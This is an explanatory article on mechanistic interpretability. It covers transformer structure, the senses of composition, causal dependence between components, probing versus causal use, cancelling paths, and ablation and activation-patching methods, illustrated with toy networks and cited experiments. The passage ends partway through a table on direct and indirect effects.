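# Compositional structure and causal relationships inside neural networks

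## What do composition and causal dependence mean in a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps. It has parts at several scales: layers, units within a layer, and the numerical connections between units. Researchers in the field of interpretability study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, using two broad kinds of evidence. They examine structure, meaning how the parts connect and what each contains, and they run experiments in which they change one part while the network is running and record what happens elsewhere. Inspecting structure usually takes less work, but whether it can replace experiments depends on what "composition" means and what it takes for one part to depend causally on another.

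### Activations, weights and layers

Training sets a network's weights, and from then on they are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from one particular input, so they change when the input does. A layer takes a list of activations (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of weights and then, in most cases, applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Without the nonlinear step, a hundred layers would collapse into a single matrix. If $a^{(0)}$ is the input and $f^{(l)}$ is the function that layer $l$ applies, then

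$$a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$$

and the last of these vectors is the output. One entry of an activation vector is a neuron. The word "component" covers any part that a researcher picks out for study, whether a layer, a neuron, a direction in the space of activations or a block of weights.

### The transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position, a running sum to which every later layer adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

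$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, Attn is the attention block and MLP is the feedforward block. Unrolling the recursion gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Each block computes its output from the sum so far, so changing one term can alter all the later ones. Researchers often treat the terms as separate contributions despite this dependence.

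An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and attention is the only place where information crosses from one token position to another. Let $x_i$ be the stream at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices. Three of them turn each $x_i$ into a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at the positions it can see, converts the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, averages the values with those weights, and multiplies the result by the fourth matrix, $W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the four matrices only ever act in two pairs:

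$$\mathrm{score}_{ij} = x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j, \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The first product is the QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which sets where the head attends. The second is the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which sets what the head copies from there and adds to the stream. A head "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix and "writes" to it when it adds its output. A typical head works in 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write to separate directions and barely interact.

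The feedforward block processes each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and the $b$ terms are constants learned in training. Because of the nonlinearity, one cannot multiply through a feedforward block the way one can multiply two OV matrices and get a meaningful result. This kind of matrix analysis therefore leaves out much of the model, since feedforward blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

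Real models add details that the formulas leave out. Most rescale the stream before each block. Some rotate queries and keys by an angle that varies with the token's position, so the score between two tokens depends on their positions as well as on the QK product. Pythia-70m, a small open model, works this way, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes it equation by equation. Newer designs, such as the mixture-of-experts blocks in DeepSeek-V3, change the inside of a block but keep the running sum.

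### Four senses of composition

"Composition" has at least four meanings in work on neural networks, and it is easy to establish composition in one sense and then argue as if this established it in another.

In the architectural sense, composition means that functions are applied in sequence, and the output of each is one of the inputs to the next. The connections between functions differ from model to model. In Gemma, a family of open models from Google, each layer's feedforward block comes after the attention block, and its input includes the attention block's output. In Pythia, the two blocks run in parallel on the same input, so neither uses the other's output within a layer.

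Composition of weights, a narrower notion, means that a later head reads the particular directions that an earlier head writes. Elhage and colleagues' main example is the induction head, which continues repeated text. Suppose the text so far is A B … A. An earlier head attends from each token to the one before it, so it adds a record to the stream at B that the previous token was A. The later head builds its keys from the stream, so the key at B carries that record. The query at the second A matches this key, so the later head attends to B, and its OV matrix raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters through the later head's keys. In Q-composition and V-composition, it enters through the queries and the values, respectively. A composition score estimates the strength of each type from the weights alone.

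A representation can also be compositional, meaning that one activation vector combines constituents that each stand for part of its content. Solinsky and Pakhomov give a three-dimensional toy case in which "noun" is (1, 0, 0), "singular" is (0, 1, 0) and "animal" is (0, 0, 1). The vector for a singular animal noun is their sum, (1, 1, 1). The constituents need not line up with single neurons. With suitably adjusted weights, the same network could use (0.5, −3, 2) for "noun", (1.5, 7, 4) for "singular" and (6, −2.5, 1) for "animal". The sum would then be (8, 1.5, 7), with no visible change in behaviour. To look for constituents in real models, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. In Pythia-70m, one feature is strongest on plural words for people, such as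 "women" and "children", and another is active mostly on plural words for objects, such as "lamps".

Finally, a task is compositional if its correct answer has the form $g(f(x))$. English subject–verb agreement is a simple example. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", $f$ finds the number of the subject (singular) and $g$ picks the matching verb form ("goes", not "go"). The task has this structure whether or not a network computes $f$ and $g$. A network that used the number of the nearest preceding noun would do well on many sentences without computing $f$, but it would choose "go" here because "keys" is plural.

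### The network as a causal model

Because this arithmetic is deterministic, a network is easy to describe in causal terms. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that fixes the variable's value given the values of the others. (Causal abstraction itself is a relation in which interventions on a simple algorithm and the matching interventions on a network give matching results.) In a network, the variables are components and the mechanisms are the equations above. An intervention replaces a mechanism, either with a constant (a hard intervention) or with a different function (a soft intervention). In a hard intervention, the experimenter overwrites a vector partway through a run and lets the rest of the computation continue. Setting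 component $A$ to the value $a$ is usually written $do(A = a)$.

On Geiger and colleagues' definition, $A$ is a parent of $B$ if, for some setting $z$ of all the other variables, two values of $A$ give different results:

$$\mathcal{F}_B(z, a) \neq \mathcal{F}_B(z, a')$$

That is a very permissive test. It allows any setting $z$ whatever, including combinations of activations that no sentence would ever produce, and it concerns only the direct link between $A$ and $B$. Claims about what a network does usually need something tied to actual use. Let $D$ be a range of inputs and $I$ a set of values that the experimenter may give to $A$. Then $B$ causally depends on $A$, relative to $D$ and $I$, if

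$$B(x) \neq B(x \mid do(A = a)) \quad \text{for some } x \in D \text{ and } a \in I$$

This is similar to the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which an effect depends on a cause if it would have occurred with the cause and would not have occurred without it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) starts from this account.

Both qualifications can affect whether one component depends on another. Suppose $B = \max(0, A - 5)$, and $A$ lies between 0 and 3 on every sentence in $D$. If the experimenter may only give $A$ values that it takes on other sentences in $D$, then $B$ stays at zero and does not depend on $A$. If the experimenter may also set $A$ to 9, $B$ becomes 4 and does depend on $A$. Two researchers who allow different values of $A$ could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same components, and both be right.

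Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar case in Pythia-70m. When they forced on a feature in the fifth layer at the last token of sentences such as "The man that the dog sees", it strongly promoted plural verbs. In ordinary runs on the same sentences, however, the feature's activation depended on the grammatical number of the nearer noun ("dog"), not that of the subject ("man"). The verb therefore depends on this feature if experimenters may set it freely, but the feature plays no part in how the network normally matches a verb to its distant subject.

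Anyone with a network's weights can recompute every number in it, so at the lowest level, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, we already know all of the causal facts. We still lack a description at a scale people can follow, and producing one means choosing larger variables. Some of these, such as neurons and attention heads, are already in the network's computation graph, the diagram of which number feeds which. Mueller and colleagues note that directions in activation space are not in this graph. Finding them requires an extra tool, such as a classifier or a sparse autoencoder, which introduces its own errors.

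In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to the causal mechanism, a function that turns causes into effects. They find that many authors now use the term for any inspection of a model's internals, so a paper with "mechanistic" in its title may make no causal claim.

### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels by the evidence needed to answer them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these levels to interpretability and argue that researchers often gather evidence at one level and state conclusions at a higher one. For example, a component $h$ might seem to track grammatical number in a model that chooses between singular and plural verbs.

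The lowest level is association, where the value of $h$ predicts the verb over many sentences, so that $p(\text{plural verb} \mid h)$ differs from $p(\text{plural verb})$. An association supports the claim that number is decodable from $h$. It does not show whether $h$ influences the verb, since some earlier component could drive both.

The next step is to intervene and measure whether $do(h = \tilde h)$ changes how often the model picks a plural verb over a set of sentences. Solinsky and Pakhomov ran this kind of test with pairs such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". They set one plural-noun feature on "dogs" to the value it takes on "dog". A later feature at the end of the sentence, which helps to select plural verbs, then moved on average 75% of the way to its value in the singular sentence. Such a result applies only to the sentences and the swap tested,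 and the direction of the swap can matter a great deal. In Gemma-2-2b, on sentences of this type, swapping the main number feature moved the verb preference 56% of the way from plural to singular but only 26% of the way from singular to plural. In Llama-3.1-8b, the effect was larger from singular to plural (69%) than from plural to singular (46%).

Averaging can also hide causal dependence. If an intervention on $h$ pushes half the sentences towards plural verbs and the other half equally far towards singular ones, the mean effect is zero, even though the verb depends on $h$ in every sentence.

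Counterfactual questions, at the top level, concern one particular run. For example, if the model wrote "The boy that holds the keys go", would it have written "goes" had $h$ taken a different value on that sentence? Joshi and colleagues regard most such claims as unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a fully specified change, because the network is deterministic and one can rerun the same sentence with the new value in place. Their objection is more convincing when the counterfactual is about a concept. "If the model had represented the subject as singular" does not specify a particular vector, and several different edits may fit the phrase equally well.

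### Decoding a value and using it

The standard tool at the level of association is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the network's activations. A linear probe for number computes $\sigma(\theta^{\top} h + b)$, where $\sigma$ here converts the result into a probability and $\theta$ is a direction in activation space. A probe can do well even if the network does not use the property. Activations are a function of the input, so a powerful enough probe can often compute the property from whatever information about the input they retain. Linear probes are less open to this objection, but even they can pick up by-products of other computations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

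Sometimes a model does use the information that a probe decodes. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes for number on BERT, a 12-layer language model. After training each probe, they erased the direction it had found by projecting each activation vector onto the space at right angles to that direction. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could recover number. Erasing the noun directions at the subject made BERT worse at choosing the verb, but erasing the verb directions there did not. So BERT does use a linear encoding of number, but it has separate encodings for nouns and verbs, and probing accuracy alone would not have shown which encoding mattered where.

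In other cases, probes can decode information that the network does not use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. Probes could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, but erasing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner, however, reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points.

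The erasure shows that the network can do without one encoding of depth in the residual stream, but it doesn't show that the network never uses depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys, they found that the decodable directions take part in computing where the second layer attends.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They trained a probe for truthfulness and split its direction into sparse-autoencoder features. Only about 12% of the features that weighed most in the probe were also among those to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. When Tiwari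 and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only ones. So the probe-only features do affect behaviour, but less than their weight in the probe would suggest. The agreement between decoding and influence also varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), directions that encode a concept's parent category often decoded well in Qwen3 14B but gave only weak control over its word predictions, while two Llama models scored fairly well on both.

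A component can also influence a model's output when probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. Replacing the activations of object tokens in the middle layers flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily, but replacing the same tokens' activations did not change the prediction. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a component has no influence, and a successful intervention does not show that a component carries the value the researcher had in mind.

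Composition in a neural network can mean that two components lie on one path through the architecture, that their weights align, that a vector splits into meaningful constituents, or that the network solves a task with two steps. As with decoding, finding composition in any of these senses may not show that one part of the network causally depends on another, so the question is when it does.

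## What does a network's architecture reveal about causal dependence?

A network's architecture specifies which components exist and which of them feed directly into which others. It is the easiest structural evidence to obtain, since anyone can read it from the code before training starts. If no path leads from component $A$ to component $B$, then $A$ cannot affect $B$, whatever the weights. A path makes an effect possible, but whether $A$ actually affects $B$ depends on the weights and the inputs.

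### The computation graph as a causal graph

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a computation graph as one whose nodes are components, with an arrow from one component to another if the first one's output is a direct input to the second. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats this graph as the network's causal graph, with the input text as the outside conditions. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) had already proved that any feedforward network has this form, by writing each neuron as a function of the layer before it.

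A component can't affect another if no path of arrows leads from the first to the second. If an experimenter overwrites $A$ and lets the run continue, any other component changes only if one of its direct inputs changes, so the disturbance can spread only along arrows. A component with no path from $A$ receives the same inputs as before and computes the same value. This is true whatever the weights are, so it holds at every stage of training.

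A transformer's architecture guarantees that some parts of the computation cannot affect others. In a language model that reads from left to right, a mask stops each position from attending to later ones, so nothing computed at the third word can depend on the fourth. Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot affect each other at that layer. But a graph of these dependencies has to cover the whole computation being studied. When a model generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so the last layer at one word can affect the first layer at the next.

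These guarantees leave most questions open. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. In 792 of these pairs, both heads are in the same layer. In the other 9,504, or 92%, a path runs from the earlier head to the later one, so the architecture determines the direction of any effect but not whether there is one.

Unrestricted interventions may reveal little that the architecture doesn't already show. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on single neurons just recovers the architecture, linking each neuron to all the neurons downstream of it. Its experiments instead change the input and leave the network itself unchanged, so every neuron stays at values that some input produces. Under this restriction, some of the paths may turn out to have no effect.

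### Paths that cancel

A tiny network shows how an effect can vanish even though every step on the way to it is real. Let the input be $x$, with two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

At $x = 1$, both hidden units equal 1 and $y$ is 0. Setting $h_1$ to 3 makes $y$ equal 2, and setting $h_2$ to 3 instead makes it −2. So $y$ depends on each hidden unit, and each hidden unit depends on $x$, but $y$ does not depend on $x$ because $y = x - x = 0$ for every $x$. In a linear network, the total effect of one variable on another is the sum of the products of the weights along each path between them. Here the sum is $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-1) = 0$.

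Researchers in causal discovery, who try to infer an unknown causal graph from data, know this problem well because they usually rely on two assumptions. The causal Markov condition, as *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) states it, is that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. It lets a researcher infer statistical independence from missing arrows. Faithfulness is roughly the converse, that causally linked variables should also be statistically dependent. It fails when causal effects cancel. In a standard example, which *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) credits to Hesslow (1976), birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises that risk. If the two effects are equally large, taking the pills and having thrombosis are statistically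 independent, even though the pills affect the risk by both routes.

Interpretability researchers already know the network's graph, so they don't need to assume faithfulness to find it. But inferring that $A$ affects $B$ because there is a path from $A$ to $B$ assumes a version of faithfulness, namely that intervening on a variable changes everything downstream. The toy network violates this assumption too, since changing $x$ leaves $y$ at zero.

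*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) reviews the debate over how safe the faithfulness assumption is. Meek argued in 1995 that violations are negligible, because exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous range. Uhler and others showed in 2013 that near-cancellations, which are indistinguishable from exact ones in limited data, are much more common. Mazaheri and colleagues add that many real systems are not random draws. They consider cancellation very likely in engineered and evolved systems, because compensating pathways keep important quantities stable. For example, gene A may affect gene C both directly and through gene B, and B may hold C steady when A's activity falls.

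Training moves a network's weights towards values that reduce the error, so the trained weights are not random draws. If the output should ignore something that an earlier component computed, a later component can learn to subtract it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such "memory management" in transformers, where some heads and neurons seemed to read information from the residual stream and write back its negative.

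*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently write in the direction opposite to the output of L0H2, a head in layer 0, and together they erase 90.7% of that output. Stopping these six heads from reading L0H2's output through their values raised the share of it left in the residual stream after the layer's attention block to 0.91, compared with 0.12 in a normal run. L0H2 therefore causes most of the erasure of its own output. It may still influence the model's predictions through components that read its output before the erasure.

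Kramár and colleagues found that routes to the output partly cancelled each other in Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in. They replaced neurons' values with those from a matching prompt about Beijing. For two neurons, the direct effect on the output was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, so the indirect routes must have cancelled most of it. These neurons were not typical, since the median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The cancellation also tended to vary with the pair of prompts, whereas in $h_1 - h_2$ the paths cancel on every input. A trained network probably contains many partial, input-specific cancellations and few exact ones, so a path is reasonable evidence of some effect but poor evidence of a large one.

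Cancellation can also hide a dependence from an experimenter who changes one variable at a time, but holding a second variable fixed can expose it. If $h_2$ stays at 1 while $x$ goes from 1 to 3, $y$ goes from 0 to 2. Mazaheri and colleagues prove that every variable with any direct effects has at least one direct descendant that it reaches by a single path, so that effect can't cancel. Their method builds outward from such links by intervening on several variables at once, which is often impossible in biology but easy in a neural network.

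Faithfulness can fail without any cancellation. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a test suite for causal discovery methods, lists deterministic relationships and XOR links among the other causes. Suppose two inputs are independent fair coin flips, and $y$ is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Then $y$ is statistically independent of each input on its own, yet changing either input always changes $y$. In the toy network, the problem is determinism. $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so no amount of data from ordinary runs could show whether a later component reads one, the other or both. Statistical tests miss the connections in these two cases, but a single intervention would reveal them.

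### Paths that carry nothing

A path can also be idle. Let

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 5), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

The connection from $x$ to $h$ has weight 1, but $h$ is zero for every permitted input. This is the same function as in the earlier example, $B = \max(0, A - 5)$, where the values the experimenter chose for $A$ determined whether $B$ depended on it. Here the limit comes from the permitted inputs, so no ordinary run could show $x$ affecting $h$.

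Attention has a softer version of this. When a head chooses between two tokens, the weight on the first is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between their scores. Raising $s$ from 10 to 12 moves the weight from 0.99995 to 0.99999, which will rarely matter. Lowering it to −2 moves the weight to 0.12. Small changes in the queries and keys therefore have almost no effect on the head, but a large change can have a large effect. Kramár and colleagues found that this causes errors in a common approximation, which uses the slope at a component's current value to estimate the effect of replacing that value with one from another prompt. The slope is close to zero, so the estimate is too, even when the replacement has a large effect.

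A path can carry a changing signal without affecting the answer. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studied two-layer transformers that sort lists of numbers. The first attention block's output feeds the first feedforward block and also continues along the residual stream to later layers. The experimenters subtracted this output from the stream just after the feedforward block had used it, then checked whether the model's top prediction stayed the same at every position of the sorted list. In general it did, so the model needed nothing from the direct path beyond what the feedforward block had already passed on. The exceptions included five training runs. At one setting (lists of 16 with a vocabulary of 1,024), the exceptions were the runs with random seeds 1, 3 and 4. The seed changes how training starts but not the architecture,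 so the architecture alone doesn't determine whether the model depends on the path.

### Counting the paths

Elhage and colleagues' path expansion makes it possible to list all the routes through a simplified transformer. Take a model with attention blocks only, and ignore the rescaling before each block. Run it once on a text, record every head's attention weights $A_{ij}$, and keep them frozen. Each head is then a linear map: it mixes positions in fixed proportions and multiplies by its OV matrix. Write $H_{l,i}$ for head $i$ in layer $l$, and $I$ for the identity, which stands for the stream passing a layer unchanged. Two layers multiply out as

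$$\Big(I + \sum_j H_{2,j}\Big)\Big(I + \sum_i H_{1,i}\Big) = I + \sum_i H_{1,i} + \sum_j H_{2,j} + \sum_{i,j} H_{2,j} H_{1,i}$$

The product of layers is now a sum over end-to-end paths. The first term is the direct path from the token vectors to the output, the next two sums cover paths through one head, and the last sum covers paths through one head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call the products in that last sum virtual attention heads, because each has its own attention pattern and OV matrix.

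At each layer, a path can go through any one of the 12 heads or skip them all, which makes 13 options. Twelve layers therefore give $13^{12}$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, paths. Only 144 of them go through exactly one head and 9,504 through exactly two, while about three quarters go through 11 or 12.

Most of these terms could be negligible, and counting them doesn't show whether they are. Elhage and colleagues measured the importance of paths of each length in a small two-layer model. They froze the attention patterns, ran the model with every head's output replaced by zero, which leaves only the direct path, and saved what each head would have written. In the next run, they added those saved outputs to the stream, which brings in the paths through one head. Repeating the procedure brings in longer paths. The change in prediction error from run to run gives the contribution of each length.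 Paths through two heads contributed little in this model.

That result covers only what heads copy, not where they attend, and the induction heads in the same model need an earlier head's output to attend to the right place. Attention scores can also be expanded, but each term combines a path on the query side with a path on the key side. A head in layer 2 has $13 \times 13 = 169$ such terms, and a head in layer 12, with all the earlier patterns frozen, has $13^{22}$, or about $3 \times 10^{24}$. Feedforward blocks can't be expanded this way because they are nonlinear. So even when we can write down every path, the architecture narrows the possible causal dependencies very little.

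### Structure and semantics in string diagrams

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, offer a formal way to separate what follows from the wiring from what depends on the weights. They use category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. A compositional model, in their sense, has two parts. One is the structure, a string diagram in which wires stand for variables and boxes stand for processes, possibly with equations between diagrams. The other is the semantics, which assigns an actual space to each wire and an actual function to each box. The assignment has to respect composition, so that the meaning of a whole diagram follows from the meanings of its boxes. (Mathematicians call such an assignment a functor.)

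In one of their examples, the season determines the rainfall and whether a sprinkler is on, these two determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is. The diagram shows only which variables feed into which others. The semantics might give the season four possible values, make rainfall a real number, and assign a particular function to each box. The same diagram could instead have neural networks or probability tables in its boxes. For a trained transformer, the diagram is the architecture and the semantics includes the learned weights.

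A no-influence argument uses the diagram alone. Suppose a process takes inputs $a$ and $b$ and produces outputs $c$ and $d$. Then $b$ has no influence on $c$ if some function $g$ gives $c = g(a)$ for every $a$ and $b$. To prove this from a diagram, we discard every output except $c$. If every output of a box is discarded, we delete the box and discard its inputs too. We repeat this step, working back towards the inputs. If no path leads from $b$ to $c$, we eventually discard $b$, and the remaining diagram gives $c$ as a function of $a$ alone.

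Tull and colleagues apply the method to DisCoCirc, a type of language model in which each person in a text has a wire and each verb is a box on the wires it involves. In "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", Claire's wire meets Alice's only after Alice's last contact with Bob, so Bob's final state cannot depend on Claire. A transformer's attention mask gives a similar guarantee for the activations at "Bob", but only because "Claire" comes later in the text. If the sentence were "Claire spoke to Alice after Alice hired Bob", the transformer would have a path from "Claire" to "Bob". In either sentence, paths run from every earlier word to the last one, where the model predicts what comes next.

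No-influence can also hold when the diagram doesn't show it. The network $y = h_1 - h_2$ has two paths from $x$ to $y$, and only the functions in its boxes show that $y$ does not depend on $x$. For this reason, the two ways Tull and colleagues read a network as a causal model can give different graphs. One reading uses the computation graph as it stands. The other keeps only the inputs and outputs, and draws an arrow from an input to an output only if the output varies with that input. For the toy network, the first graph has paths from $x$ to $y$ and the second has no arrow. Tull and colleagues expect exact no-influence to be rare in trained deep networks and approximate no-influence to be the most one can hope for, so researchers have to measure how strong each influence is.

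Tull and colleagues define an interpretation as an extra mapping from parts of a model to human concepts, so drawing a transformer as a string diagram does not by itself make it interpretable. An abstract interpretation says what a variable stands for, such as brightness, and a concrete one says what its values mean, such as 0 for dark and 1 for bright. A decision tree usually has both throughout. In a transformer, the input tokens have clear meanings, but the queries, keys, values and heads have none by default. Researchers may be able to interpret some of these after training, but Tull and colleagues doubt that they can interpret them all, since nothing forces a network to use human concepts or to keep each concept in one place.

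### The model and the world

The causal structure inside a model also need not match the causal structure of what the model is about. McGrath and colleagues treat a network's computation graph as its causal graph, but they say they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data. Tull and colleagues call questions about the model itself M-type and questions about the world W-type, and they warn that an answer to one type often looks like an answer to the other.

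In one example, a model predicts a person's risk of a stroke from age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. It gives one person a 15% risk, which we can assume is exactly right for people with those features. A standard explanation tool scores each feature's contribution, giving +0.2 to exercise habits and −0.1 to body mass index. These scores approximately describe how the prediction responds to its inputs, but they are not a guide to avoiding a stroke. Changing exercise habits would probably change body mass index too, and the model may have learned a correlation that has nothing to do with what causes strokes.

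The causes of a model's output are harder to separate from causes in the world when the model is itself part of that world. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with two pets and a salary £5,000 higher. This is true of the bank's decision, because the model makes it. But buying two pets would not make the applicant any more likely to repay.

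A language model's architecture also doesn't show which word a verb agrees with. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the form of "goes" depends on "boy" and not on "keys". The architecture provides paths from both words to the position where the model predicts the verb, and it would provide the same paths for a language with different agreement rules.

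## How do interventions test whether one component affects another?

Researchers find out which paths in its architecture a trained model uses by intervening on a component and measuring how the output changes. They choose the component, the value to replace it with, and the measurement. The usual measurement is a logit difference. Logits are the scores a language model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities, so the logit for "goes" minus the logit for "go" shows how much higher the model scores the singular verb than the plural.

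Mueller and colleagues write the effect of such a change as

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

where $m$ is the measurement, $x$ is the input, $z_1$ is the value that component $z$ normally takes on $x$, and $z_2$ is its replacement. They call this an indirect effect because $z$ stands between the input and the output. Intervention methods differ mainly in where $z_2$ comes from and in which other components may respond to it.

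### Ablation

Ablation removes what a component contributes. Suppose a component outputs 10 when the subject is singular and 12 when it is plural, and a later component adds a constant −11. The total is −1 or +1, and its sign decides the verb. Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0, which makes the total −11 on every sentence. The model now strongly favours singular verbs, although the original total was never more than 1 from zero. Mean ablation sets the output to its average (11, if both kinds of sentence are equally common), so the total is 0 and the model has no preference. Resampling ablation uses the component's output on a randomly chosen sentence, so the total is still −1 or +1 but doesn't depend on the current subject.

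Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose mean ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild* because zero ablation gave noisy results. They suggested that later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across the sentences being averaged over, so the choice of sentences determines what it tests. The average may also be a value that the component never produces on a real input, whereas resampling always uses a value that some input produced.

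### Patching in two directions

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second prompt that differs in some chosen respect, such as "The dogs that the woman sees" for "The dog that the woman sees". An experimenter can corrupt a normal (clean) run by inserting a value from the second (corrupted) prompt, or restore a corrupted run by inserting a value from the clean one. Researchers often call these noising and denoising. Let $Y(p, M(p'))$ be the output on prompt $p$ when component $M$ takes the value it has on prompt $p'$. If $p$ is the clean prompt and $p'$ the corrupted one, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define the two effects as

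$$\text{corrupting: } Y(p, M(p)) - Y(p, M(p')), \qquad \text{restoring: } Y(p', M(p)) - Y(p', M(p'))$$

Corrupting $M$ tests necessity: whether the model's usual behaviour requires $M$'s normal value. Restoring $M$ tests sufficiency: whether $M$'s normal value is enough to bring that behaviour back when everything else starts from the corrupted prompt. The two tests can give different results. In the following cases, $a$ and $b$ are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

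| How the output is computed | Corrupt only $a$ | Restore only $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y = 1$ only if both are 1 | $y$ falls from 1 to 0 | $y$ stays at 0 |
| $y = 1$ if either is 1 | $y$ stays at 1 | $y$ rises from 0 to 1 |

Corrupting and restoring components each miss some effects when used alone. Corrupting a component won't reveal its effect if another component can take over its job. Restoring one in a corrupted run won't either, if it works only together with another component that is still corrupted.

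*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) applies both tests to models that solve logic puzzles step by step. At the positions where a model chooses its next premise or rule, restoring about 3% of the attention heads brought back nearly all of the clean logit difference. For the decision to stop choosing premises, it brought back roughly 60–85%. Most of the heads that read facts and rules from the prompt had much less influence in either test. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many heads read the same information, in which case no small set of them would be sufficient or necessary.

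Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) point out in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* that "necessity" and "sufficiency" describe the results of particular tests. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each B or C, and measured how its preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. When the Bs came first, setting one attention head's output to zero removed 91% of this change. Replacing that head's output with its average from prompts with the other number of Bs reproduced the change almost exactly. But the rest of the model was still active, so this doesn't show that the head could produce the change on its own.

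### Direct and indirect effects

A component can affect the output both directly and through other components. Take a network with

$$b = a, \qquad y = 2a + 3b$$

and change $a$ from 1 to 0. In the normal run, $b$ is 1 and $y$ is 5.

| Intervention | $y$ | Fall in $y$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set $a$ to 0 and let $b$ recompute | 0 | 5 | Total effect |
| Set $a$ to 0 but hold $b$ at 1 | 3 | 2 | Direct effect |
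| Leave $a$ at 1 but set $b$ to 0 | 2 | 3 | Effect through $b$ |

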